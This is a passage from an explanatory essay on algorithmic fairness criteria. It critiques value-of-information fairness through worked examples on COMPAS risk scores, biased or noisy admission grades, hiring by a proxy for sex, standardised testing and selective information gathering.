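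### The loss of calibration

The original predictions estimate how often people with a given record reoffend, according to the data. The repaired predictions still do this for white defendants but not for Black defendants. Among people with a repaired score of 0.45, about 45% of white defendants and about 58% of Black defendants will have a new offence on record within two years.

This matters because someone else will use the score. If a judge detains everyone with a score above 0.5, they will release Black defendants with a recorded risk of up to 63.5%, but white defendants only up to 50%. Some people would welcome this difference to offset other disadvantages, but a judge who mistakes the score for a probability won't know they are applying it, and a judge who knows about the deduction can add the 0.135 back. It would be clearer to leave the prediction alone and put the penalty into the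 utility function for the decision to detain, where everyone can see and debate it. The college simulation does this by keeping its estimates of who will graduate accurate and changing only the value of admitting someone.

### Prior offences and the record of reoffending

Jørgensen and colleagues choose charge degree because it would be legitimate to use even if it were substantially correlated with race. They don't explain why the same isn't true of prior offences. Many people would think ten prior offences are at least as good a reason for a higher risk score as a felony charge instead of a misdemeanour.

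If prior offences were essential too, the deduction would have to cover only the racial gap among defendants with the same charge degree and the same number of prior offences. Jørgensen and colleagues don't report this gap, which is the most important number missing from the experiment. If it were 0.05, for example, λ would be 0.10 and the deduction would be five percentage points instead of 13.5. If reoffending itself were essential, the original function would pass without a deduction, as with graduation.

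The best argument for leaving prior offences out is that they may partly measure policing. If the police stop and charge Black people more often for the same behaviour, a Black defendant will have a longer record than a white defendant who has done the same things. This argument applies equally to the outcome. The data show only whether the authorities recorded a new offence, not whether the person committed one, so a perfectly calibrated prediction of recorded reoffending could still overstate the danger that Black defendants pose.

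A bias of this kind could justify a correction, much as biased colleagues justified one at the hospital, but the COMPAS repair does not measure it. The deduction equals the gap in recorded reoffending at equal charge degree, and it would be the same size even if the records were perfect. Bias in the records would explain the whole gap only if Black defendants' true average risk were about 0.425 instead of 0.56. About a quarter of their recorded reoffending would then have to result from heavier enforcement, beyond any similar effect for white defendants.

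A flat deduction is probably also the wrong kind of correction. If heavier enforcement inflated every Black defendant's recorded risk by the same proportion, correcting for it would reduce a risk of 80% to about 61% and a risk of 20% to about 15%. The penalty instead subtracts 13.5 percentage points from each, leaving 66.5% and 6.5%, so it reduces the first risk too little and the second too much.

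A more defensible repair would take actual reoffending as the essential feature and subtract only the estimated effect of unequal enforcement. This would require evidence of how often the police learn of offences by each group, such as surveys of victims or offenders. The COMPAS data don't contain such evidence.

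## The decision rules that follow when data are biased or missing

Adopting a fair utility function doesn't improve the data. A court that changes what it wants from a risk score still has the same police records, and an employer who stops caring about parental leave still has the same CVs. The decision maker has to find the best rule for the usable inputs, some of which may be biased or be only weakly related to the essential features.

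Jørgensen and colleagues call a decision rule *VoI-fair* if it meets three conditions:

- The utility function is VoI-fair.
- No other rule based on the usable inputs has a higher expected utility.
- Each input that the rule uses adds value. If the decision maker lost one of them and kept the others, the best achievable expected utility would fall.

The same fair utility function can therefore lead to very different rules depending on what is in the file.

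### Why each input must add value

Suppose a college knows nothing about its applicants except which of two groups they belong to. Its utility for each applicant is the person's ability if it admits them and 0 if it rejects them. Ability is the essential feature, so this utility function passes the test. Ability averages 0 in both groups, so the college expects the same utility whether it admits everybody, nobody, or everyone in just one group.

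Without the third condition, the rule that admits one whole group would count as VoI-fair, because it ties for best. The third condition excludes it, since group membership adds no value. The only rules left admit everybody, nobody, or each person with the same probability. The condition also applies when the college can't see group membership but knows something correlated with it, such as a surname that doesn't help predict ability.

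A decision maker can always satisfy the third condition by dropping inputs that add nothing, one at a time, until every remaining input matters. But this prevents discrimination only when there is an exact tie. Suppose average ability were 0.01 in one group and −0.01 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person from the lower group would be more able 49.4% of the time. Group membership would have a little value, and the VoI-fair rule would admit everyone in the higher group and no one in the lower.

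### Correcting a biased grade

Now give the college a school grade as well. In this example from Jørgensen and colleagues, ability is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in two equally large groups. Teachers favour one of them:

grade = ability + α × S

Here S is 1 for the favoured group and −1 for the other, and α is the size of the bias. A college that knows S can subtract α × S from each applicant's grade to recover their ability exactly. The best rule admits everyone whose ability is at least 0, which is half of each group.

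This rule is VoI-fair, although it treats people with the same grade differently. If α is 1, a grade of 0.5 means an ability of 1.5 in the disfavoured group and −0.5 in the favoured group, so the college admits the first applicant and rejects the second.

If the college can't see S, its best rule with α = 1 is to admit everyone with a grade of at least 0. It then admits 84% of the favoured group and 16% of the other, although ability has the same distribution in both. The favoured applicants it wrongly admits have abilities between −1 and 0, and the other applicants it wrongly rejects have abilities between 0 and 1. Not seeing S also lowers the college's average utility per applicant from 0.40 to 0.24.

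The utility function passes the test in both cases, and the rule that admits 84% and 16% also counts as VoI-fair. Jørgensen and colleagues find that rule unacceptable and conclude that the college needs better data. Here the missing data are the protected attribute.

They give the same cut-off for a bias of any size, but it is the best rule only if α is no larger than 1. With a larger bias, the grade starts to reveal the group. Suppose α is 2. An applicant with a grade of −1 has an ability of 1 if they belong to the disfavoured group and −3 if they belong to the favoured group. An ability of −3 is so rare that the applicant has a 98% probability of belonging to the disfavoured group. Likewise, an applicant with a grade of 1 almost certainly belongs to the favoured group and has an ability of −1.

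The best rule therefore admits only people with grades between −2 and 0 or above 2. It admits 52% of the favoured group and 48% of the other, so using the grade as a proxy for S undoes most of the bias. But it also gives an applicant with a grade of 1 a reason to do worse in school, which no college could defend to its applicants. The college would not need such a rule if it knew S.

The college needs to know how large the bias is to correct for it. If α is 0.5 but the college subtracts 1, it will admit 31% of the favoured group and 69% of the other. The college can't work out α from the grades alone. With α = 1, grades average 1 in one group and −1 in the other, but they would look the same if teachers were unbiased and the groups differed in ability by that amount. Subtracting the difference would be right only in the first case. To find out which case it is in, the college needs other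 evidence of ability, such as how admitted students from each group later perform.

### What happens when people don't see the group

*Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and Mu, 2022) proves a more general result about hiding group membership. A regulator decides which inputs to allow, and someone else then chooses the most accurate algorithm. A group's *error* is the average loss from wrong decisions about its members. Regulators may weigh accuracy and fairness differently, but they all prefer smaller errors for both groups and a smaller gap between those errors.

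Banning group membership as an input makes every such regulator worse off exactly when the other inputs are *group-balanced*, meaning that the best algorithm for each group makes smaller errors for that group than for the other. The biased grade is group-balanced. With α = 1, a cut-off of 1 makes no mistakes about the favoured group and many about the other, and a cut-off of −1 does the opposite.

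Liang and colleagues also show that, once the algorithm can use group membership, banning any other input that matters to its decisions makes every such regulator worse off, however biased the input is. They apply this result to standardised tests in college admissions. It also supports the decision to keep the COMPAS score as an input.

These results assume that a formula makes the decision. Often a person decides with the help of a prediction, and can usually tell which group an applicant belongs to. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis (2025) studies this situation with a formal model and a laboratory experiment, and finds that leaving group membership out of the prediction may fail to reduce disparities in the final decisions and in some contexts increases them.

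The biased grade suggests one way this could happen. If the prediction already uses S, it equals the applicant's ability, and an admissions officer has nothing to correct. If the prediction ignores S, the officer has to make the adjustment. An officer who believes the disfavoured group is less able will lower its members' estimates when they should be raised.

Even people who could make the right correction may prefer not to. The University of Amsterdam's *Bias is not colour blind* (2025) describes research on hiring in which people often avoided learning candidates' gender or race. They knew that ignoring this information would make their decisions more biased and less accurate, but they feared appearing biased. With a formula that corrects automatically, they would not have to make this choice.

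Hiding information about candidates' protected characteristics may also draw attention to it. Liu (2024) asked survey respondents to act as employers and found exploratory evidence that restricting this information made respondents more interested in it. But Liu does not think giving employers more information is enough, because it leaves their grounds for discriminating in place.

Together these studies are good evidence that withholding group membership can backfire, but not of how often it does. In Höltgen and Oliver's experiments, by contrast, models that ignored the protected attribute produced smaller gaps between groups. The effect of withholding it in a particular decision depends on whether the other inputs understate one group's merits, and whether the decision maker would use group membership to correct this or to act on a prejudice.

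### Grades that conceal who is able

Sometimes knowing S isn't enough. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, the grade equals ability for everyone in one group. In the other group, discrimination reverses the grades of able people, so someone with an ability of 1 gets −1. Less able people in this group keep their true grades, so someone with an ability of −1 also gets −1.

A grade in the second group therefore shows how far someone is from average, but not in which direction. An applicant from this group with a grade of −1 is equally likely to have an ability of 1 or −1, which gives an expected ability of 0. Expected ability is also 0 at every other grade, so the college expects exactly as much from admitting any member of this group as from rejecting them.

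Jørgensen and colleagues say that any best rule is VoI-fair in this example, including rules that admit no one from the second group. Their own definition is stricter. A college that looks only at grades and admits everyone with a grade above 0 will admit the able half of the first group and nobody from the second, where all grades are 0 or below. Its average utility is 0.20 per applicant, and knowing S couldn't raise it, because the college is indifferent about everyone in the second group.

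S therefore adds no value once the college knows the grade, and under the third condition the college may not use it. Among rules based on the grade alone, only the one that admits nobody from the second group is best, so it is the only rule that meets the definition.

The college could instead admit the able half of the first group and toss a coin for each member of the second. Its expected utility would be the same, and able people in the second group would have a 50% chance of a place instead of none. But the coin toss uses S, so it doesn't meet the definition. The condition that prevented arbitrary exclusion when the college knew only group membership therefore requires the college to exclude able people in the second group here.

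Jørgensen and colleagues find it unclear which rule would be fairest in this case. A coin toss also admits less able applicants from the second group, while the college admits no such applicants from the first. But the college loses nothing on average by tossing a coin, and it is hard to see how rejecting the whole second group could benefit its able applicants. At the very least, the definition should allow S to be used to break ties in favour of people disadvantaged by biased or missing data.

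A little more evidence would remove the tie. Suppose the college added an exam that classifies people as able or less able with 60% accuracy. Someone in the second group with a grade of −1 who passed would have an expected ability of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and someone who failed would have −0.2. The college would admit those who passed. Knowing S would then have value, because the same grade and exam result from a member of the first group would still mean an ability of −1.

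### Hiring by hair length

The most troubling example involves no bias in the data at all. An employer is hiring for physically demanding work and, for some reason, knows only the length of each applicant's hair. Physical strength is the essential feature. There are two sexes of equal size, which we can call A and B, and S is 1 for A and −1 for B. With the paper's coefficients set to 1, the model is:

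- strength = S + chance
- hair length = S + chance
- utility of hiring = strength, and rejecting someone brings 0

The two "chance" terms are drawn separately from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The zero point on both scales is arbitrary, and only people with strength above 0 are worth hiring. In this invented population, the sex that is stronger on average also has longer hair.

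The utility function depends only on strength and the decision, so it passes the test. The best rule is to hire everyone with a hair length above 0, because their expected strength is positive. Hair length is the only input and it adds value, so the rule is VoI-fair. It hires 84% of sex A and 16% of sex B.

Among people of the same sex, hair length does not predict strength. The employer hires the long-haired applicant only because long-haired applicants are more likely to belong to sex A, so the rule uses hair length purely as a proxy for sex.

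Hiring by hair length is also equivalent to a lottery that gives every member of sex A an 84% chance of a job and every member of sex B a 16% chance. Hair length is unrelated to strength within each sex, so the lottery would hire the same proportion of each sex, and the people hired would be just as strong on average. An employer who announced such a lottery would plainly be discriminating by sex.

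This is awkward for a criterion whose stated purpose is to remove the incentive to infer the protected attribute. The incentive disappears only in the hypothetical case where the employer already knows everyone's strength. That employer would get an average utility of 0.58 per applicant, whether or not it also knew their sex. The employer who actually has to make the decision sees only hair length and gets 0.34, and learning each applicant's sex would raise this by 0.16, to 0.50.

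In the parental leave case, a fair utility function made it safe to keep a CV gap in the file. But the hair example shows that the criterion still allows the use of an input that predicts an essential feature only because it predicts the group.

### Is the choice of strength to blame?

Jørgensen and colleagues accept that hiring by hair length seems unfair, partly because an applicant could change the outcome by getting a haircut. But they never claimed that VoI-fairness was enough to make a rule fair, so the example doesn't refute the criterion.

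That answer is consistent, but it makes the test less promising in practice. The test doesn't cover the inputs the employer can use, so someone who checks only the utility function will get no warning when those inputs are poor. The function is the same whether the employer has a precise strength test or a photograph of each applicant's hair, and the employer could correctly advertise its hiring as "VoI-fair" in either case.

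They also suggest that someone who objects to the rule may not really think strength is essential. If nothing is essential, the repair described earlier subtracts each sex's average strength and makes hair length useless. The third condition then requires a rule that treats all applicants the same, such as a lottery with equal chances.

This gives a more acceptable result, but the objector may reject the reason for it. Suppose the employer later buys an accurate strength test. Under the adjusted function, a member of sex B with a strength of −0.5 counts as 0.5, and a member of sex A with a strength of 0.5 counts as −0.5. The employer would hire the weaker person for heavy physical work and reject the stronger one.

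Many people would want the employer to use strength when it can measure it, but not to guess someone's strength from their sex. No choice of essential features can express this view, because it is about which evidence is acceptable, and the essential features describe only what should matter. If strength is essential, the employer may infer it from anything, including sex. If strength isn't essential, the employer has to correct even a perfect measurement of it.

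### Undesert, and the comparison with a lottery

Jørgensen and colleagues also defend the rule using a measure of mistakes they call *undesert*. If the employer hires someone with a negative utility, undesert is the size of that negative number. If the employer rejects someone who would have had a positive utility, undesert is the utility lost. Otherwise it is zero. For example, a person of strength −2 who is hired contributes 2, and a person of strength 0.5 who is rejected contributes 0.5.

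For any rule:

expected undesert = expected utility of hiring exactly the right people − expected utility of the rule

The employer cannot change the first term on the right. The rule with the highest expected utility therefore always has the lowest expected undesert, and no rule the employer could use makes smaller mistakes on average than a VoI-fair one.

The following table compares four rules in the hair example. Under each rule, the employer hires half of the applicants. The first would require an accurate strength test, and the third would require the employer to know each applicant's sex.

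| Rule | Sex A hired | Sex B hired | Average strength of those hired | Expected undesert per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire by strength | 84% | 16% | 1.17 | 0 |
| Hire by hair length | 84% | 16% | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Hire by sex | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Equal lottery | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.58 |

The problem with hiring by hair length is that the employer hires the wrong individuals. Under this rule, a member of sex B who is strong enough for the job has a 16% chance of getting it, whereas an equally strong member of sex A has an 84% chance. Hiring by strength produces the same shares of each sex, so an objection to the shares alone would apply to both rules.

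A lottery gives both of them a 50% chance, but it hires fewer strong applicants than hiring by hair length does. Out of 1,000 applicants, about 421 members of sex A and 79 members of sex B are strong enough. Hiring by hair length gives jobs to about 354 of the strong members of sex A and 13 of the strong members of sex B, and the lottery gives jobs to about 210 and 40. The lottery therefore hires about 27 more strong members of sex B but 144 fewer strong members of sex A, so about 117 more jobs go to people who aren't strong enough.

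Those figures are the best argument for the rule based on hair length, and they show why Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that it is worse than a rule that treats everybody alike. A lottery would be hard to justify if the job were rescuing people from fires, because the loss of strength could lead to deaths. Equal chances for equally strong people would seem more important for a job such as stacking shelves, if the main loss were the employer's.

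Undesert can't settle this, because minimising it is just another description of maximising expected utility. Someone who doubts that an employer should maximise expected utility with such poor data gets no new reason to accept the result from learning that it also minimises undesert. The word "undesert" also makes the measure sound more moral than it is. For example, the hospital that preferred unqualified doctors would minimise undesert by hiring the least qualified applicants.

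The measure also supports a rule that is harder to accept than hiring by hair length. If the application form recorded sex, an employer following the VoI-fair rule would ignore hair, hire every applicant of sex A and reject every applicant of sex B. Expected undesert would fall from 0.24 to 0.08 in each sex. The theorem of Liang and colleagues also implies that, because hair length is group-balanced, every regulator of the kind they consider would prefer the employer to know applicants' sex.

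For sex B, undesert falls under complete exclusion even though strong members can no longer get jobs. Most of the 0.24 under the hair-length rule came from weak members who were hired because of their long hair, and exclusion prevents those mistakes. The measure treats an undeserved job as the same kind of wrong as an undeserved rejection. If we count only undeserved rejections, the average for sex B is 0.07 under the hair-length rule, 0.08 under complete exclusion and 0.04 under the lottery. For sex A, the figures are 0.17, 0 and 0.54.

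In the biased-grade example, adding S to the file made the admission rates equal, but here it makes the hiring rates as unequal as possible. The college used S to interpret evidence about each individual, whereas the employer would use it in place of such evidence. The definition of a VoI-fair rule doesn't distinguish between these uses.

### The recommended procedure, and the incentive to collect better data

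Jørgensen and colleagues combine their advice in a flow chart. In outline, the decision maker should:

1. Choose the essential features and check whether the utility function is VoI-fair.
2. Change the utility function if it fails.
3. Find the best rule for the usable inputs, and make sure that it doesn't use inputs that add no value.
4. Ask whether the resulting rule is ethically acceptable.
5. If it isn't, reconsider the essential features and the original utility function, or collect better data.

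They offer no formal criterion for the fourth step, which relies on judgement. They suggest that the VoI-fair rule may still be the best option when better data aren't available, and advise against deliberately choosing a rule that does worse under a fair utility function. An employer who prefers a lottery to hiring by hair length would go against that advice.

Collecting better data is the most convincing of their answers, provided that the new data concern strength. Suppose the employer adds a strength test whose errors average 0 and have a variance of 1, equal to the variance of strength within each sex. The pass mark then depends on how likely the employer thinks the applicant is to belong to sex A, and could range from almost −1 for someone with very long hair to almost 1 for someone with very short hair. If the variance of the errors were 0.1, the pass mark would stay between −0.1 and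 0.1, so hair length would hardly matter even if the employer were still allowed to use it.

But the employer has to want the test, and under this procedure an employer with a good proxy has less reason to pay for it. The value of learning everyone's strength equals the expected undesert of the best available rule. An accurate test is therefore worth 0.24 per applicant to an employer who sees hair length, 0.08 to one who sees sex, and 0.58 to one who would otherwise have to use an equal lottery.

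If the test cost 0.1 per applicant, the employer who knew everyone's sex would exclude sex B rather than buy it, while the other two employers would buy it. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge, of another example, that being forced to use a bad rule might encourage people to collect better data, but they don't consider this a serious answer to what should be done with the data available. That is fair if the decision can't wait. But an employer who hires every year has time to collect better data, and requiring it to use a lottery until it tests applicants' strength might lead to better decisions than letting it keep using the proxy.

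## When information about one group is poorer

The employer could not use hair length to tell which individuals were strong within either sex. More often, the available data describe the members of one group well and those of another badly. A college may know what a top grade means at schools that have sent it students for decades, but not at a school it has never dealt with. Jørgensen and colleagues construct an example in which two groups differ only in how well the data describe their members.

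### Equal ability, unequal grades

In both groups, ability is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An applicant's grade is their ability plus a random error that averages 0. The variance of the error is 1 in group A and 2 in group B. The college sees each applicant's grade and group. Its utility from an applicant is their ability minus 1 if it admits them and 0 if it rejects them. Ideally, it would admit everyone with an ability above 1, which is about 16% of each group.

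A high grade is partly luck, so the college has to discount it. If the error variance is v, the best estimate is:

expected ability = grade / (1 + v)

Expected ability is therefore half the grade in group A and a third of the grade in group B. The college wants an expected ability of at least 1, so the cut-off is a grade of 2 in group A and 3 in group B.

Grades in group A have a variance of 2, so the cut-off is 1.41 standard deviations above the average and 7.9% of the group get in. In group B, the variance is 3, the cut-off is 1.73 standard deviations above the average, and 4.2% get in. An applicant with an ability of 2 needs an error of at least 0 to get in from group A, which has a probability of 50%, and an error of at least 1 from group B, which has a probability of 24%. Among applicants whose ability is above 1, the college admits about 33% in group A and 16% in group B.

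The utility function depends only on ability and the decision, so it passes the test with ability as the essential feature. The rule is also VoI-fair, because both grade and group add value. Jørgensen and colleagues concede that the rule seems unfair. In their version, group B makes up only 1% of applicants, but group size doesn't affect the cut-offs. The calculations below use groups of equal size unless otherwise noted.

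Poor information hurts group B only because the college is selective. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) cites an earlier proof that a decision maker of this kind under-represents the group with noisier information when it selects fewer than half of the candidates. If the college wanted everyone with an ability above −1, it would admit 92% of group A and 96% of group B. An applicant with an ability of −2, who should not get in, would have a 50% chance of admission in group A and 76% in group B.

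### What a grade is worth in each group

Without grades, the college would expect a utility of −1 from each person it admitted, so it would reject everyone and get 0. With grades, it gains the share of people it admits multiplied by the amount by which their average ability exceeds 1:

- group A: 0.0787 × (1.319 − 1) = 0.025 per person
- group B: 0.0416 × (1.234 − 1) = 0.010 per person

Knowing everyone's ability exactly would be worth 0.083 per person in either group. Grades provide about 30% of that gain in group A and 12% in group B.

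These figures show how to write the demand that information be worth the same for every group, which is a second requirement alongside value of information fairness:

value of the usable inputs in group A = value of the usable inputs in group B

Both values are per member of the group. The example satisfies value of information fairness but fails this second requirement.

As with the protected attribute, the result can depend on the threshold. If the college wanted an ability of 10, grades would be worth almost nothing in either group, so the requirement would hold trivially. A stricter version would compare the groups under every utility function that depends on ability. *Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness* (2022) uses Blackwell's theorem to study such comparisons. According to this theorem, one source of evidence is at least as valuable as another for every decision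 exactly when someone could reproduce the second by scrambling the first. Adding more random error to group A's grades would produce grades like group B's, so no college that cares about ability could find group B's grades more valuable.

The requirement also measures what the college gains, which may differ from what applicants gain. When the college wants to admit everyone with ability above −1, grades are again worth 0.025 in group A and 0.010 in group B, although group B now has the higher admission rate.

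### Making the better grades worse

The college can meet the second requirement by adding a random error with a variance of 1 to every grade in group A. Grades are then equally unreliable in both groups, the cut-off is 3 for everyone, and the college admits 4.2% of each group. The grade is worth 0.010 per person in both groups.

Philosophers call this kind of change *levelling down*, because it achieves equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. The cut-off for group B was already 3, so none of its members gains a place. An applicant from group A with an ability of 2 now has a 24% chance of a place, down from 50%. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that the noise increases undesert in group A and leaves it unchanged in group B.

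Levelling down can help group B if the number of places is fixed. Suppose the college must still admit 6% of all applicants. With the extra noise, it admits 6% of each group, and a group B applicant with an ability of 2 has a 31% chance of admission, up from 24%. The average ability of admitted students falls from 1.29 to 1.15. A member of group B could reasonably want this, although the college knows no more about them than before.

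Some researchers study deliberately withholding information for such reasons. Bai, Munagala and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Multi-agent Persuasion with Submodular Constraints*, study an intermediary who reveals only part of what it knows about candidates to a decision maker who always picks the best. In their example of research funding, knowing every proposal's exact quality would force a winner-take-all choice between nearly equal proposals. *Majorized Bayesian Persuasion and Fair Selection* (2024) examines how much more an intermediary should reveal so that picking the best also gives a fair result, for instance when a local agency knows more about the needs of the people it serves. Revealing more about people whom the decision maker knows little about avoids the objection to levelling down, but someone must first have that information.

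The second requirement looks better as a standing rule that a college knows about in advance. In the original example, there are 99 applicants from group A for every one from group B. Averaging in a second, independent grade for the applicant from group B would halve the error variance, so the college would no longer need to add noise to anyone's grades. It would gain about 0.015 on each of the 100 applicants, or about 1.5 in total from one extra grade. Without the requirement, that grade is worth only 0.015 to the college.

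### What other constraints require

The table compares the best rule with several alternatives. Each pair of figures gives group A first and group B second.

| Rule | Grade needed | Share admitted | Chance at ability 2 | College's gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule | 2 and 3 | 7.9% and 4.2% | 50% and 24% | 0.025 and 0.010 |
| Ignore group membership | 2.48 for both | 4.0% and 7.6% | 32% and 37% | 0.021 and 0.006 |
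| Equal admission rates | 2.20 and 2.70 | 6.0% for both | 42% and 31% | 0.024 and 0.009 |
| Noise added in group A | 3 for both | 4.2% for both | 24% for both | 0.010 for both |
| Reject everyone | none | 0% | 0% | 0 |

If the college ignores group membership, group B gets more places than group A, because group B's noisier grades include more very high ones. This is the reverse of the example with biased grades, where hiding group membership hurt the disfavoured group.

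Equalised odds requires applicants of equal ability to have the same chance of admission in both groups. That chance rises more steeply with ability in group A, so no pair of finite cut-offs can equalise it at every ability level. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that a rule with cut-offs must admit everyone or no one, and that rejecting everyone is better because the average applicant's utility is −1. They add that the college can also satisfy equalised odds by adding noise in group A.

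No rule that satisfies equalised odds can do better than this. Abilities have the same distribution in both groups, so if people of equal ability have equal chances, the college must gain the same amount per person from each group. It can't gain more than 0.010 per person from group B, whatever it does with the grades, so equalised odds requires levelling down in this example.

Counterfactual fairness is stricter still. If an applicant from group A had belonged to group B, their grade would have contained a different random error and could have been almost anything. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that only rules that ignore grades can be counterfactually fair, and the best such rule again rejects everyone.

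*Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) considers the same kind of noise but asks whether someone reviewing a decision would want to know the recipient's group. Here the reviewer would, because under the best rule about 66% of the applicants admitted from group A have an ability above 1, compared with 61% from group B. Admission is therefore a slightly weaker sign of ability in group B.

### The case for equal admission rates

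Jørgensen and colleagues object that demographic parity would force the college to admit people from group B whose expected ability is too low, or to reject people from group A whose expected ability is high enough. They agree that equal admission rates would be attractive, and would result if the college could see ability. But they think it may be too late to achieve them when the college has only the grades, and that the answer is to reduce the noise in group B.

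Their objection is strongest when the noise is extreme. Suppose the error variance in group B were 24. Expected ability would be a twenty-fifth of the grade, and the best rule would admit almost nobody from the group. If the college had to admit 7.9% of the group anyway, the average ability of those admitted would be 0.37, well below the 1 that the college wants.

With an error variance of 2, equal admission rates reduce the college's total gain from grades by much less, about 5%. The additional students from group B have expected abilities between 0.90 and 1, and the group A applicants they replace have expected abilities between 1 and 1.10. If group B makes up 1% of applicants, the loss is about 0.15%, and the cut-off for group A barely changes.

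The example also stipulates that the two groups are equally able, which is the assumption that usually makes equal admission rates controversial. The best rule admits group B at about half the rate of group A only because the college understands group B's grades less well. Members of group B did not cause that, and an able applicant from the group could fairly ask the college to accept a 5% loss to reduce the effect. The argument is weaker when nobody knows whether the groups are equally able, and a college can't learn this from grades that may also be biased.

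Equal rates also don't give equally able people equal chances. An applicant with an ability of 2 still has a 42% chance of admission in group A and 31% in group B. A lower cut-off admits more members of group B, but it doesn't help the college tell which of them are able.

### Equal average pay, unequal places

Economists have disagreed since the 1970s about whether having poorer information about one group amounts to discrimination. In one part of Phelps's 1972 model, workers in two groups have the same range of productivity, but an employer's test is less reliable for one group. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) explains that individuals with the same test result may then receive different wages, while the two groups receive the same average wage.

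In the college example, suppose an employer paid each person a base wage plus their expected ability. Someone with a grade of 2 would get 1 above the base wage in group A but 0.67 above it in group B, while someone with a grade of −2 would get 1 below it in group A but 0.67 below it in group B. The employer underpays the able members of group B and overpays the less able ones, and the two effects cancel.

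Aigner and Cain argued in 1977 that a model in which groups receive equal average wages does not describe economic discrimination. They reserved the term for cases where equally productive groups receive different average wages because the employer's information about them differs. This happens when pay isn't proportional to expected productivity, for example because the employer dislikes risk. College admission is similar because an applicant gets either a whole place or nothing. Overestimating a weak applicant in group B doesn't compensate an able one if both remain below the cut-off.

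Chambers and Echenique (2018), in *A characterization of "Phelpsian" statistical discrimination*, study a broader version of this definition. They count a difference in information as discriminatory if some kind of firm would pay the two groups differently on average. By that standard, group B's noisier grades are a problem even if the present employer pays both groups the same, because another employer using the same grades could pay them differently on average.

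Hiding group membership doesn't necessarily prevent such outcomes. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) considers a decision maker who sees only a risk score that equals the best estimate of ability. In the college example, that score would be half the grade in group A and a third of it in group B. The college would apply a single cut-off of 1 without needing to know group membership, yet it would admit 7.9% of group A and 4.2% of group B. The paper finds that reducing the uncertainty narrows the disparity.

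### Whether to drop a standardised test

Colleges rarely rely on a single grade, and removing one source of information can make the others matter more. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020, last revised June 2026) extends Phelps's model to several sources, such as grades, recommendation letters and a test. Because a college in this model knows how biased and how noisy each source is for each group, it can subtract the bias, but it can't remove the noise.

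They prove that a selective college under-represents the group with less reliable information, and that the students it admits from that group are less able on average. The group's most able members are also less likely to be admitted than equally able people in the other group, although this gap eventually shrinks for people whose ability is so high that even noisy information reveals it. If information improves only for the better-known group, the other group's share of places falls.

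A standardised test can reduce the difference, but only for people who take it. Suppose the college adds a test with an error variance of 1 in both groups, and has places for 6% of applicants. Everyone in group A can take the test, and nobody can apply without it.

| Policy | Group B's share of places | Average ability of students |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 35% | 1.29 |
| Test, everyone in group B can take it | 46% | 1.58 |
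| Test, two-thirds of group B can take it | 37% | 1.52 |

Dropping the test would increase group B's share only if fewer than about 61% of its members could take it. Garg and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in general, and that it depends on how informative the test and the other sources are for each group. When everyone can take the test, dropping it always lowers the average ability of the students admitted from each group, but it may raise or lower group B's share.

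The threshold could matter in practice. Garg and colleagues cite Joshua Hyman's finding that for every ten poor American students who score high enough for college on the SAT or ACT, another five would do so if they took either test, but they take neither. That suggests about two-thirds of able poor students have access to the tests, which is close to the threshold in this invented example. In simulations that Garg and colleagues calibrated to data from the University of Texas at Austin, dropping tests improved every measure in some realistic cases and worsened every measure in others.

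Evidence also conflicts on which groups a test measures badly. Aigner and Cain cited research that found the SAT revealed less about the abilities of African-American students than of white students. A University of California task force reported in 2020 that test scores predicted performance better for under-represented groups. The studies come from different periods and may not measure the same thing, so a college should check how well the test works for its own applicants before deciding which group needs better information.

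Students' choices complicate the decision further. In the same paper, Garg and colleagues consider two colleges, where only the preferred one requires a costly test. Some mid-range students skip the test because they are sure of a place at the second college, while weaker students take it because it is their only chance. As a result, the preferred college can end up with less able students than its rival.

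### Paying for more information

A decision maker can pay to learn more about particular people instead of lowering its standards or dropping a test. *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2019) models a lender that divides one budget between checking applicants and making loans. Checks are most useful for applicants close to the cutoff, where a new fact could change the decision.

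In their example, a lender has $2,000, a loan costs $400 and a check costs $50. Five applicants have good credit histories, and a loan to any of them has an expected social value of $750. Eight others have no formal history. A loan to any of them is equally likely to be worth $1,000 or $0, so its expected value is $500, but a check would show which it is. Without checks, the lender lends to the five people with histories, for an expected total of $3,750. If it checks all eight people without histories, it expects to find four whose loans are worth $1,000 each. The budget just covers the eight checks and four loans, for an expected total of $4,000.

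The people with credit histories then get nothing. Checking one person costs $50 and has an even chance of leading to a $400 loan, so the lender spends $250 on average for an expected value of $500. That is $2 of value per dollar, compared with $1.88 for a loan to someone with a history. A small increase in the cost of a check, to more than about $67, would reverse this, and the lender would do best to check nobody and again lend only to people with histories.

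Cai and colleagues therefore also let policymakers set a minimum total value for each group. Suppose a check costs $80 and the group without histories must receive at least $1,000 of value. Without checks, the lender would make two loans to that group and three to the other, for a total value of $3,250. With checks, it could examine two people, lend to the one it expects to be worth $1,000, and spend the rest on the other group. The total would average $3,700, only $50 less than with no minimum. Cai and colleagues prefer such a minimum to a requirement of equal error rates, which can harm the people it is meant to protect.

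In *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018) aim to equalise error rates by collecting more features about the group that is harder to classify. An established method instead replaces some predictions about the easier group with random ones. Noriega-Campero and colleagues object that neither group would prefer this, since it makes one worse off and doesn't help the other. A second version of their method collects features person by person and stops when the predicted probability is high or low enough.

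They tested both versions on four public data sets, including a survey of 70,305 Mexican households used to predict poverty. With the same average number of features per person, collecting different amounts for different groups produced fewer errors in both groups than randomising did. Deciding how much to collect for each individual usually reduced errors further. This is good evidence against randomising. But with a fixed budget, collecting more features for one group can mean collecting fewer for the other, so the better-known group may still lose accuracy compared with a system that ignores parity.

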